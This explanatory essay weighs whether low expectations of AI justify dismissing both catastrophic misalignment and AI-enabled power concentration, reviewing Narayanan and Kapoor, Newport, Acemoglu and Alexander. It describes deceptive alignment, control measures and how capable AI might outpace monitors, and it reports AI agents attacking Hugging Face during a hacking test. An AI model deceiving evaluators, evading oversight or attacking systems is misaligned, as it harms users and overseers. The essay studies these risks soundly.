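# Can low expectations of AI justify dismissing both misalignment and AI-enabled concentration of power?

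## What does it mean to dismiss both risks because AI will stay limited?

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns two catastrophes. In one, AI systems escape human control and act against the people who built them. In the other, the systems obey the small group that controls them, and that group uses them to take power that nobody else can check. Some skeptics dismiss both because they expect AI to stay limited, or to spread too slowly to transform society soon. Here, *low expectations* refers to that belief, and the *joint dismissal* is the position that this belief is enough reason to dismiss both catastrophes.

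The position is appealing because one belief about technology would settle two large disputes. Whether it can do so depends on what the skeptic thinks AI will fail to do and what they mean by dismissing a risk.

### The two catastrophes

*Catastrophic misalignment* is large-scale and possibly irreversible harm from AI systems that act against the intent of their developers and users. This definition follows *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. It separates misalignment from misuse, where a user means harm, and sets aside everyday failures such as a chatbot's toxic replies. Misalignment arises without bad intentions, because people find it hard to specify completely and correctly what they want.

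The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an AI that takes literally its goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires money, influence and control over resources because they help it make paperclips, and once nobody can stop it, it turns everything into paperclips, including what humans need to survive. This simple version doesn't explain why nobody notices and switches the AI off first. The usual explanation is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use, and acts on its real goal only when it has enough power to get away with it.

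Extreme power concentration means a small group of people holding power that no election, court, market or revolt can check. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example. In 2029, a US company named Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and each improvement speeds up the next. Rivals, including some in China, start the same process within months. The US government, alarmed about China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisors.

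By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor that would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to, because the news, briefings and advice already pass through their systems. No AI system rebels in this scenario. Apex's systems serve Apex, so making them more faithful to their developer's wishes wouldn't help anyone else.

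*Ordinary concentration of power* covers gains in market, political or surveillance power that fall short of this, and the world already has a good deal of it. 80,000 Hours puts the wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion and counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1% (Walmart, the largest by revenue, earns about 0.6%). AI could raise those shares or make surveillance cheaper while voters, judges and competitors remain able to push back. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding as serious but not catastrophic harms. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

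The Apex story starts with an ordinary concentration of power, which becomes extreme somewhere around the merger. A dominant company under government review is a familiar problem, but once the reviewers can get information about the economy only through the company's own software, it is hard to say who could still check the company's power.

### The argument

Written out, the joint dismissal has three steps:

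1. Catastrophic misalignment and extreme power concentration both need transformative AI.
2. Transformative AI is not coming within the period that matters for today's priorities.
3. So neither catastrophe deserves priority now.

Much depends on what "transformative" means. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a higher bar than it sounds, and Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much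 larger than any he could attribute to the Black Death, the world wars or the "second" industrial revolution.

Electrification was part of that second revolution, so an AI as important as electricity might well not count as transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word more loosely and describe electricity as both transformative and normal. Two people can therefore agree about how much AI will matter and still disagree about whether it will be transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

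The definition of transformative AI also concerns AI's effect on society, and depends little on how closely AI resembles a human mind. Karnofsky's post allows for systems that transform society while lacking many human abilities. Showing that AI will not match people in every ability therefore does not show that transformative AI is far off.

The argument for dismissing extreme power concentration has two premises: that it needs transformative AI, and that transformative AI is not coming. If AI counts as transformative because of its effects, the first premise is true almost by definition, since any AI that let a handful of people rule without check would have changed society enormously. But the second premise then already includes the claim that no such takeover is coming, which the argument was supposed to establish. If "transformative AI" instead means a level of ability, such as being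 able to do nearly all the work people do, researchers can at least gather evidence about when it will arrive. The first premise then becomes doubtful, because a weaker system might be enough for a takeover by people well placed to use it.

### Capability, product, deployment and diffusion

Skeptics conclude that transformative AI is far off for two different reasons. Some believe in a *capability ceiling*, meaning that present methods will stop short of human-level ability. Others believe in *slow diffusion*, meaning that AI's effects will take decades because people and institutions adopt it slowly, even if capabilities advance fast. These views are easily confused. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor are puzzled by readers who came to favor their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model, since their forecast of gradual change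 never assumed that capabilities would stop improving.

A *capability* is something a machine or method can do. A *product* packages that capability for customers to use. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give language models as an example of a capability and an AI code editor as an example of a product. *Deployment* makes the product available to customers. *Diffusion* is the longer social process in which use of the product spreads and people adapt their work, their firms and sometimes their laws to it.

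American factories show how far apart these can be. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Factories probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power, but the motors of the time usually had less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison's, turned the idea into a practical product with reliable, more powerful motors. By late 1886, 250 of them were running in American cities.

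Electric motors changed factories little at first. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Even this use of electricity was unusual, as electric motors still made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive in US factories in 1899, according to David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

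The large gains came when owners stopped treating the motor as a substitute steam engine. They first gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later gave individual machines their own motors. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light single-story building, laid out in the order materials moved through it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to capital and labor had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

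David and Wright give several reasons for the wait. Old plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, partly because utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. Wages also rose steeply once mass immigration from Europe ended, and firms changed how they hired and assigned workers at about the time they were rebuilding their plants.

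It took nearly four decades to get from a working motor to a surge in the national statistics, and limits on what motors could do were not the main reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They grant that diffusion is probably slightly faster now because a company can offer a new model to millions of people overnight. But people don't necessarily use the models they can access. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, they report, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

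National averages hide the gains of early adopters, though, and those gains matter for power. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Average wages rose, but labor's share of income fell. Early adopters pulled ahead without waiting for the rest of the economy. A more productive factory is far from unchecked power. Still, slow diffusion is a better reason to expect slow change across a whole society than inside a single company, ministry or army that has decided to reorganize around AI.

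### Why consistency is in question

People who dismiss both risks treat them alike, which makes some sense. Taking over a country requires planning, persuasion, hacking or force. If AI systems could not do these things for themselves, it is not obvious how they could do them for a chief executive or a general. Conversely, 80,000 Hours says that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the people who control such systems seize it.

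If a skeptic describes AI as an unreliable text generator when discussing misalignment, but as an irresistible tool of domination when discussing technology companies or the surveillance state, they need to explain why their view of AI's abilities changes.

The skeptic may be thinking only of ordinary concentration of power, which fairly weak AI could plausibly make worse. That position is consistent, but it doesn't address extreme concentration. Or the skeptic may argue that people can make up for what AI can't do. A head of government already has legal authority, money and an army, and needs AI only for the rest, while a rogue system would start with none of these. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for dismissing both risks. If a human takeover requires less from AI than an AI takeover does, low expectations could rule out the AI takeover without ruling out the human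 one.

A skeptic may also doubt misalignment for reasons unrelated to AI's limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They argue mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. In their later guide, they say this argument overlaps little with their argument about economic effects, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Even if they are right about control, it does not protect everyone else from an operator who uses AI to seize power. Their essay also leaves out military AI, and 80,000 Hours describes a coup with automated forces as one route to a power grab.

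### Four meanings of "dismiss"

A skeptic who dismisses a risk may mean that it is impossible, improbable, not yet worth acting on, or less urgent than other problems. Low expectations of AI support some of these claims much better than others.

Low expectations of AI cannot show that either risk is impossible, because a forecast about the next few decades doesn't cover what comes after. Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence as usually conceived is incoherent, but they do not say that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They call it speculative, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which further measurements resolved.

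Skeptics who call powerful AI improbable need at least a rough estimate of its probability. Their own sources may not help much, since Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Muehlhauser reports that Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Even if a skeptic halved that figure, there would still be at least a 5% chance of a change as large as the industrial revolution, which few people would ignore if they believed it.

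The position *not yet worth acting on* most naturally suits someone who thinks transformative AI will come late, but it also assumes that preparation can start late. Winter and Bullock reject that assumption in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They argue that governments need a long time to build the institutions required to regulate well, and that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. This argument is more likely to persuade an undecided reader than a committed skeptic, because one of its premises is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. Someone confident that transformative AI is forty years away can accept all their claims about lead times and still postpone the work.

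A risk can be *less urgent than other problems* and still be quite likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of comparison when they rank inequality and surveillance above the catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours places extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, partly because it knows of only a few dozen people working to prevent the AI-driven kind. These rankings conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary concentration of power could be the larger problem for society as a whole while one more researcher could still do more good by working on the extreme kind.

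## Who expects little from AI, and what do they expect?

Some economists calculate that AI will save money on too few tasks to raise national output by much, which is another reason to expect little from it in the near future, besides a capability ceiling and slow diffusion.

If a laboratory built a human-level system next year, anyone who had predicted that AI capabilities would level off below human level would be wrong, but those who had predicted slow diffusion could still be right, because hospitals, courts and factories might take a long time to use it.

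### A ceiling on present methods

In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build such AI. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If it is, he says, building it would take many technical innovations beyond today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Making those models larger would not be nearly enough.

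The labs answer that they don't need to know how to build a superintelligence, because their models will program better versions of themselves, which will program better ones still. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. Newport describes it as a story that Silicon Valley futurists have told since the 1960s, and he complains that it lets people discuss science fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

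Newport's complaint is fair when a forecast assumes that the loop will work. But an old idea can turn out to be right, and he doesn't say which step of the loop would fail. He gives good reason to think that nobody can promise superintelligence soon, but that doesn't show it is far off. Superintelligence also requires more capability than transformative AI does. A system could do most of the work in a modern economy, and change society as much as the industrial revolution did, without being too capable for people to control.

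The ceiling also applies only to LLMs. Newport himself points out that the AI systems that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with LLMs. To argue that AI as a whole will stall, a skeptic also has to predict how quickly researchers will find something better. Someone can expect LLMs to stall without expecting the same of AI in general. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, doesn't think LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence, and he has spent years working on alternatives to them.

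Disappointing products often make a ceiling on AI progress look more plausible. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's GPT-5 model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and that critics like him seemed more moderate after its release. But Marcus was judging one release in 2025, and companies have put out much stronger models since. A single release, weak or strong, is poor evidence of where a whole line of research ends.

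### Decades to put AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the label "skeptic". In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that their view could be considered skeptical only "in the Silicon Valley bubble". They compare AI to electricity and say their expectations about its effect on jobs are toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, much as the internet does today.

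They have low expectations only about timing. They expect the large changes to take decades, and when people who expect superintelligence soon ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025.

They start from the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that developing it is only the first step. They see four stages between a new method and a changed society, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them.

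Progress in methods has been rapid, and their argument depends least on this stage. Even so, they see limits here, arguing in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade it has relied on one design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations. Publishing more papers may not help, and they cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more.

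Products improve more slowly than methods because a system that can do something may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better technology let developers drive the cars in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which they used to improve the technology again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round. Developers face a milder form of this problem in many ordinary businesses. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so they may have to repeat the trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

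Test scores don't show how well AI can do a professional's job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks that would change the legal profession most, such as preparing a filing, are also the hardest to test, because reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like.

Once a product exists, people still have to change their habits. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That was enough to raise labor productivity by between one-eighth and seven-eighths of a percentage point. Doctors were also slow to change: in American Medical Association surveys, about 11% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and about 12% did in 2024. These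 figures are two or three years old, but they show that use can lag far behind access.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, users also have good reason to hold back from using AI. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly recognizing cases that doctors had already caught. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

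Changes to organizations and laws are the hardest to predict, because many parties often have to agree on them. Factory owners could at least rebuild their own plants when they electrified. Air traffic control, by contrast, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm in the delay. Narayanan also cites radiology in his slides. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at some identifiable task.

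The stages also slow each other down. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, so slow adoption delays the next version. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor give recursive self-improvement so little space. An AI system that improved its own design would still need drug trials, customers and legislation.

They tell readers that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, but they admit in a footnote to the same guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement. The footnote is the better guide to what would test their view. If AI systems could invent methods, build the products and run the trials with little human help, several of the four stages would speed up at once, and the historical comparison with electricity would be much weaker.

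Narayanan and Kapoor have so far kept applying the framework. Their essays include one from February 2026 on legal services and one from June 2026 arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

### A small effect on the economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, gives the best-known numerical forecast. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and asks how much AI will save on each. He then uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that turns savings in one part of the economy into a gain for the whole:

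> productivity gain ≈ share of the economy made up of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. If AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks that make up a tenth of the economy, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 2%.

Acemoglu's own inputs are smaller. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, traces his share of affected tasks to two earlier studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other supplied the share of those tasks that firms would find worth automating, 23%. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%, the "about 5% of tasks" that Acemoglu still cites. His April 2024 draft put the productivity gain at no more than 0.71%, which implies an average saving of about 15% on the affected tasks.

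He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55%, because the available studies had measured AI on easy tasks with clear right answers, and he expected it to save less on hard ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that both estimates cover a whole decade, so even the higher one comes to about 0.07% a year. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

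Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast since. The paper appeared in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, and he explained his estimates again that May in a video, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nobel Laureate Busts the AI Hype* (2025). In April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Two months later he repeated his figures of 0.55% and 5%, along with a rise in GDP of 1% to 1.5%, in an interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

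Such stability isn't necessarily a strength, because the low answer comes from the inputs, not the formula. If firms found it worthwhile to automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, the same 15% saving would give about 3% over the decade. If the savings doubled as well, it would give about 6%. Researchers estimated the inputs in 2023 and 2024, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. Anyone who relies on 0.55% today needs a reason to think that the share of tasks and the savings have stayed about the same.

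Acemoglu expects little from AI largely because of his view of its capabilities. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do), and he doubts that AGI is close. He says current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas across fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable. His forecast therefore depends more on the limits of AI's capabilities than a formula about costs might suggest, and he would have to change his inputs if models learned to do these things reliably.

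*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different objection, arguing that Acemoglu's paper claims to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could have one. His formula counts savings on tasks that people already do, but not work that nobody could do before, which Acemoglu himself thinks is where the best gains would come from. His example is podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. But he thinks companies are building something else. In MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he says marketing AI agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition" because developers should be designing them to improve what people can do. So his low estimate is partly a criticism of the industry's choices, and he could accept that the same technology would be worth more if companies developed it differently.

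### What they say about the two risks

Newport rejects the extinction scenario because he rejects the superintelligence it requires, but he thinks the labs can still do harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Newport calls the experiment reckless and compares it to sending experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants outside intervention because he no longer trusts the labs to behave reasonably. His essay criticizes how a small group of companies is pursuing AI, but it doesn't discuss concentrated power or what those companies could do to everyone else if they succeeded.

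Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power more seriously than catastrophic misalignment, which they call by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They imagine a company so large that its failures would "take down civilization with it", for instance because one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They argue that the concentration of power would then be a bigger problem than the risk of an accident. In one of his slides, Narayanan tells the audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

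This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with older technologies better than the word "normal" might suggest. Railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T were normal in their sense, and Thompson (2026) uses them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* to explain that powerful monopolies requiring government intervention are part of the usual pattern. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly mean ordinary concentration of power, which they think is unlikely to be an existential risk.

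Acemoglu says that nothing can be ruled out, but that killer robots are not the main threat. In elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, a September 2026 interview, he prefers to talk about loss of control. The phrase usually refers to AI systems escaping their makers, but he means that voters and elected governments are losing control. He thinks this is already happening because a handful of companies are developing AI to automate work and centralize power.

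Acemoglu also thinks misalignment is real. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes him as saying that current models are obviously doing things "misaligned with human objectives". He then asks whose objectives should count, given how much wealth and political influence AI leaders have gained. He suspects that the labs are producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. On Social Europe's *Daron Acemoglu* page, a summary of one of his essays applies this idea to the Hugging Face attack. It attributes the agents' behavior to a flaw in how labs train their models, and says the agents joined in because other agents were doing it. If this is right, models can act against their developers' intent without being anywhere near superintelligent, although the harm so far has been well short of catastrophic.

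His darkest political warning comes from a mathematical model in "Automation and Repression", a June 2026 paper with Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr that the Turkish newspaper Sözcü summarizes in *Yapay zeka demokrasiyi yok edecek*. The model begins with a stable democracy. As machines take over work, workers receive a smaller share of income and wealth builds up among the owners of capital, who can either share it or turn to repression. As automation advances, the owners become more likely to support a repressive regime, and workers have less influence to stop them because the economy needs less of their labor.

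Acemoglu's worry about repression comes much closer to extreme power concentration than a complaint about monopoly does, but it is hard to reconcile with his economic forecast. An economy that automates only 5% of its tasks with AI over ten years still needs nearly all its workers. He could reply that AI adds to decades of automation by robots and ordinary software, or that the danger lies further ahead. Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* describes a *Nature* article in which he links the threat to democracy with the race to build AGI, which could displace workers on a scale no earlier technology has matched. His worry about the power of AI companies fits his low expectations of AI, but his worry about repression is stronger if those expectations are wrong.

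None of these writers dismisses both misalignment and concentration of power on the basis of low expectations alone. Newport uses low expectations to reject a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but he doesn't extend the argument to people using AI to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case against catastrophic misalignment mainly on control rather than slow diffusion. Acemoglu has the lowest economic forecast of the group but worries the most about who controls AI.

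| Author | Ground for low expectations | View of catastrophic misalignment | View of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | Capability ceiling: LLMs will not lead to superintelligence | Rejects the extinction scenario; expects serious but smaller harm from reckless experiments | Does not discuss it in his September 2026 essay |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow diffusion: products, habits, organizations and laws change over decades | Speculative; people can control AI without first solving alignment | Serious, but unlikely to be existential; they set military AI aside |
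| Acemoglu | Small economic effect: about 5% of tasks and 0.55% productivity growth in ten years | Possible, but not the main threat; current models are already misaligned in smaller ways | A central worry: a few companies are centralizing power, and further automation could make elites favor repression |

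## Do low expectations justify dismissing catastrophic misalignment?

A capability ceiling would rule out catastrophic misalignment if the ceiling were low enough. Slow diffusion gives weaker protection, and a forecast of small economic gains gives almost none. The difference comes from what an AI system would need in order to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended:

1. *Ability.* The system can hack, plan, persuade or do something else well enough to cause harm on a huge scale.
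2. *A persistent unintended goal.* It pursues something its developers and users didn't want, and keeps pursuing it when they push back.
3. *Access to power.* It has, or can get, the money, computers, permissions or machinery it needs to act.
4. *Failure of oversight.* Nobody notices in time, or the people who notice can't stop it.

A catastrophe requires all four, so a skeptic needs to rule out only one.

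Newport's argument that LLMs won't lead to superintelligence is about ability. It may also cast doubt on whether they will have persistent goals, since a system that plans badly could hardly hide its aims for months. But to justify dismissing catastrophic misalignment, the argument must show that LLMs will stay below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, which may be well short of superintelligence. Human hackers already do serious damage, and a company can run hundreds of copies of a model at once.

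Slow diffusion mainly limits AI systems' access to power. If banks, hospitals and electricity grids take decades to hand decisions over to AI, a misaligned system has less to misuse in the meantime. But this protection depends on AI systems getting their power only from people who choose to adopt them. A system that can break into a bank's network can gain power there even if the bank never adopted it.

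Acemoglu forecasts how much firms will save on their tasks, but an AI system could be very dangerous without saving anyone money. For example, a model that could shut down an electricity grid might add nothing to productivity. His doubts about what models can do are relevant to the risk of catastrophic misalignment, but we can learn very little about that risk from his figure of 0.55%.

Nor do any of these reasons for low expectations show that oversight will work. Narayanan and Kapoor make most of their case there.

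### Keeping capable AI away from power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor break the usual worry into two steps, from growing capability to power and from power to loss of control. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, so a highly capable model with no internet connection, money or passwords has very little power.

People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from becoming powerful, so they focus on alignment to keep a powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust alignment as the main defense. They want to prevent AI systems from gaining power, however capable they become.

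Most of their methods come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Before the agent starts work, auditors test it on old invoices, including some fraudulent ones, and repeat the test every few months. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent has only the access its task requires, so it can read invoices and pay suppliers on an approved list but can't add a supplier or open the payroll system. Monitoring software alerts an employee when a payment looks unusual. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the day's total passes a limit, and a fail-safe blocks payments if the agent malfunctions. The company can reverse any payment for a day or two after it's made.

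None of this requires the company to know the agent's goals. A misaligned agent could still waste money, but not much, and probably not for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to supervise AI without approving its every action, helped by simpler, more reliable AI systems that monitor the more capable ones. They think that if a person had to approve every action, either the person would start approving without checking or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI.

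They expect companies to do this mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, with regulation where self-interest isn't enough. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a company's product. A car crash on a public street is easy to trace, but the public may see no sign of an AI agent misbehaving inside a company's own network.

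Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI systems will have to earn power gradually. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This answers the simple paperclip story well, where the AI takes its orders too literally. It works less well against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would pass the early tests and misbehave afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals, and better AI helps them detect it.

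Companies don't always react to bad behavior as the robot story suggests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. In the reply, Scott Alexander gives the counterexample of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 an untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Alexander concludes that the least cautious organizations will set the pace of adoption, and that studying hospitals tells us little about those organizations. Ethan Zuckerman, who is sympathetic to the normal technology view, discussed an earlier Grok malfunction in Prospect and worries that "normal" implies AI's behavior is as understandable as that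 of older technologies. If it isn't, a system's good behavior in a minor job is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a major one.

### Control and slowness are separate arguments

Very little of this depends on AI spreading slowly. Fast adoption would be safe, at least as far as misalignment goes, if people could control AI systems well. Without good control, one badly contained system might cause a disaster even if most of the economy had barely started using AI.

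This is why Narayanan and Kapoor let readers accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they base the safety argument on the claim that controlling AI without aligning it needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An economist can consistently expect AI to take forty years to change hospitals and expect a lab to lose control of its best model next year.

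Slowness helps the control argument a little, since people have more time to learn from small failures. But the argument depends much more on the claim that AI systems won't become meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is far more tractable if this is true. They think it will remain true as AI improves, because better AI makes its users more capable too. For instance, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

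So although they reject an absolute limit on AI's abilities, they still assume a relative one, that people with AI tools will always roughly keep up with AI working alone. Skeptics who use the control argument also rely on this prediction, and slow adoption in law firms and hospitals doesn't support it.

### Alexander's reply and their answer

Alexander accepts that control belongs in any safety plan. In his group's scenario, a mediocre control system gives humanity time to find something better. He grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But he expects AI to become far more capable, and he thinks control suits only the early period, when AI is close to human level.

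Alexander explains why with a joke by James Mickens about computer security, in which your enemy is either the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad or somebody else. A good password will probably protect you from somebody else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. Alexander adds that spy agencies, which do face enemies like this, don't rely on cybersecurity alone. The CIA presumably has excellent passwords, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. He argues that people dealing with a superintelligent system would likewise need to know whether it was plotting against them, which is a question about alignment.

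This is also a problem for the claim that people with AI can keep up with AI, since that requires the AI helping them to be aligned with them. In the payments example, the software that watches for odd transactions might run on the same model as the agent making them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler systems as overseers, which partly addresses this, but a simple overseer may not understand what a much more capable agent is doing.

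Alexander's other objection is that the adopters that matter most in his scenario, the AI labs, the government and the military, will be among the first. He argues that the labs face little regulation, know how to use AI and have no particular reason to wait. He also cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If he is right, slow diffusion mainly delays AI in places where a misaligned system would have the least power to gain.

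In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the reply a good-faith effort that mostly talks past them. They decline to answer it point by point, but respond on two matters. Alexander's case depends on recursive self-improvement, and they answer that obstacles outside the system would still hold it back. They also say he misunderstands their claim about human abilities. He argues that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters, but they are comparing AI with people using the best available tools, including AI.

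The response about human abilities clarifies their prediction but adds little reason to believe it. The response about outside obstacles is more convincing about the economy than about safety. Laws and customers' habits don't disappear when a model gets better at programming. Passwords and network barriers are also outside the model, but a good enough hacker can get past them.

### What makes a risk speculative

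When Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, they mean that research might show whether the risk is real, as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4.

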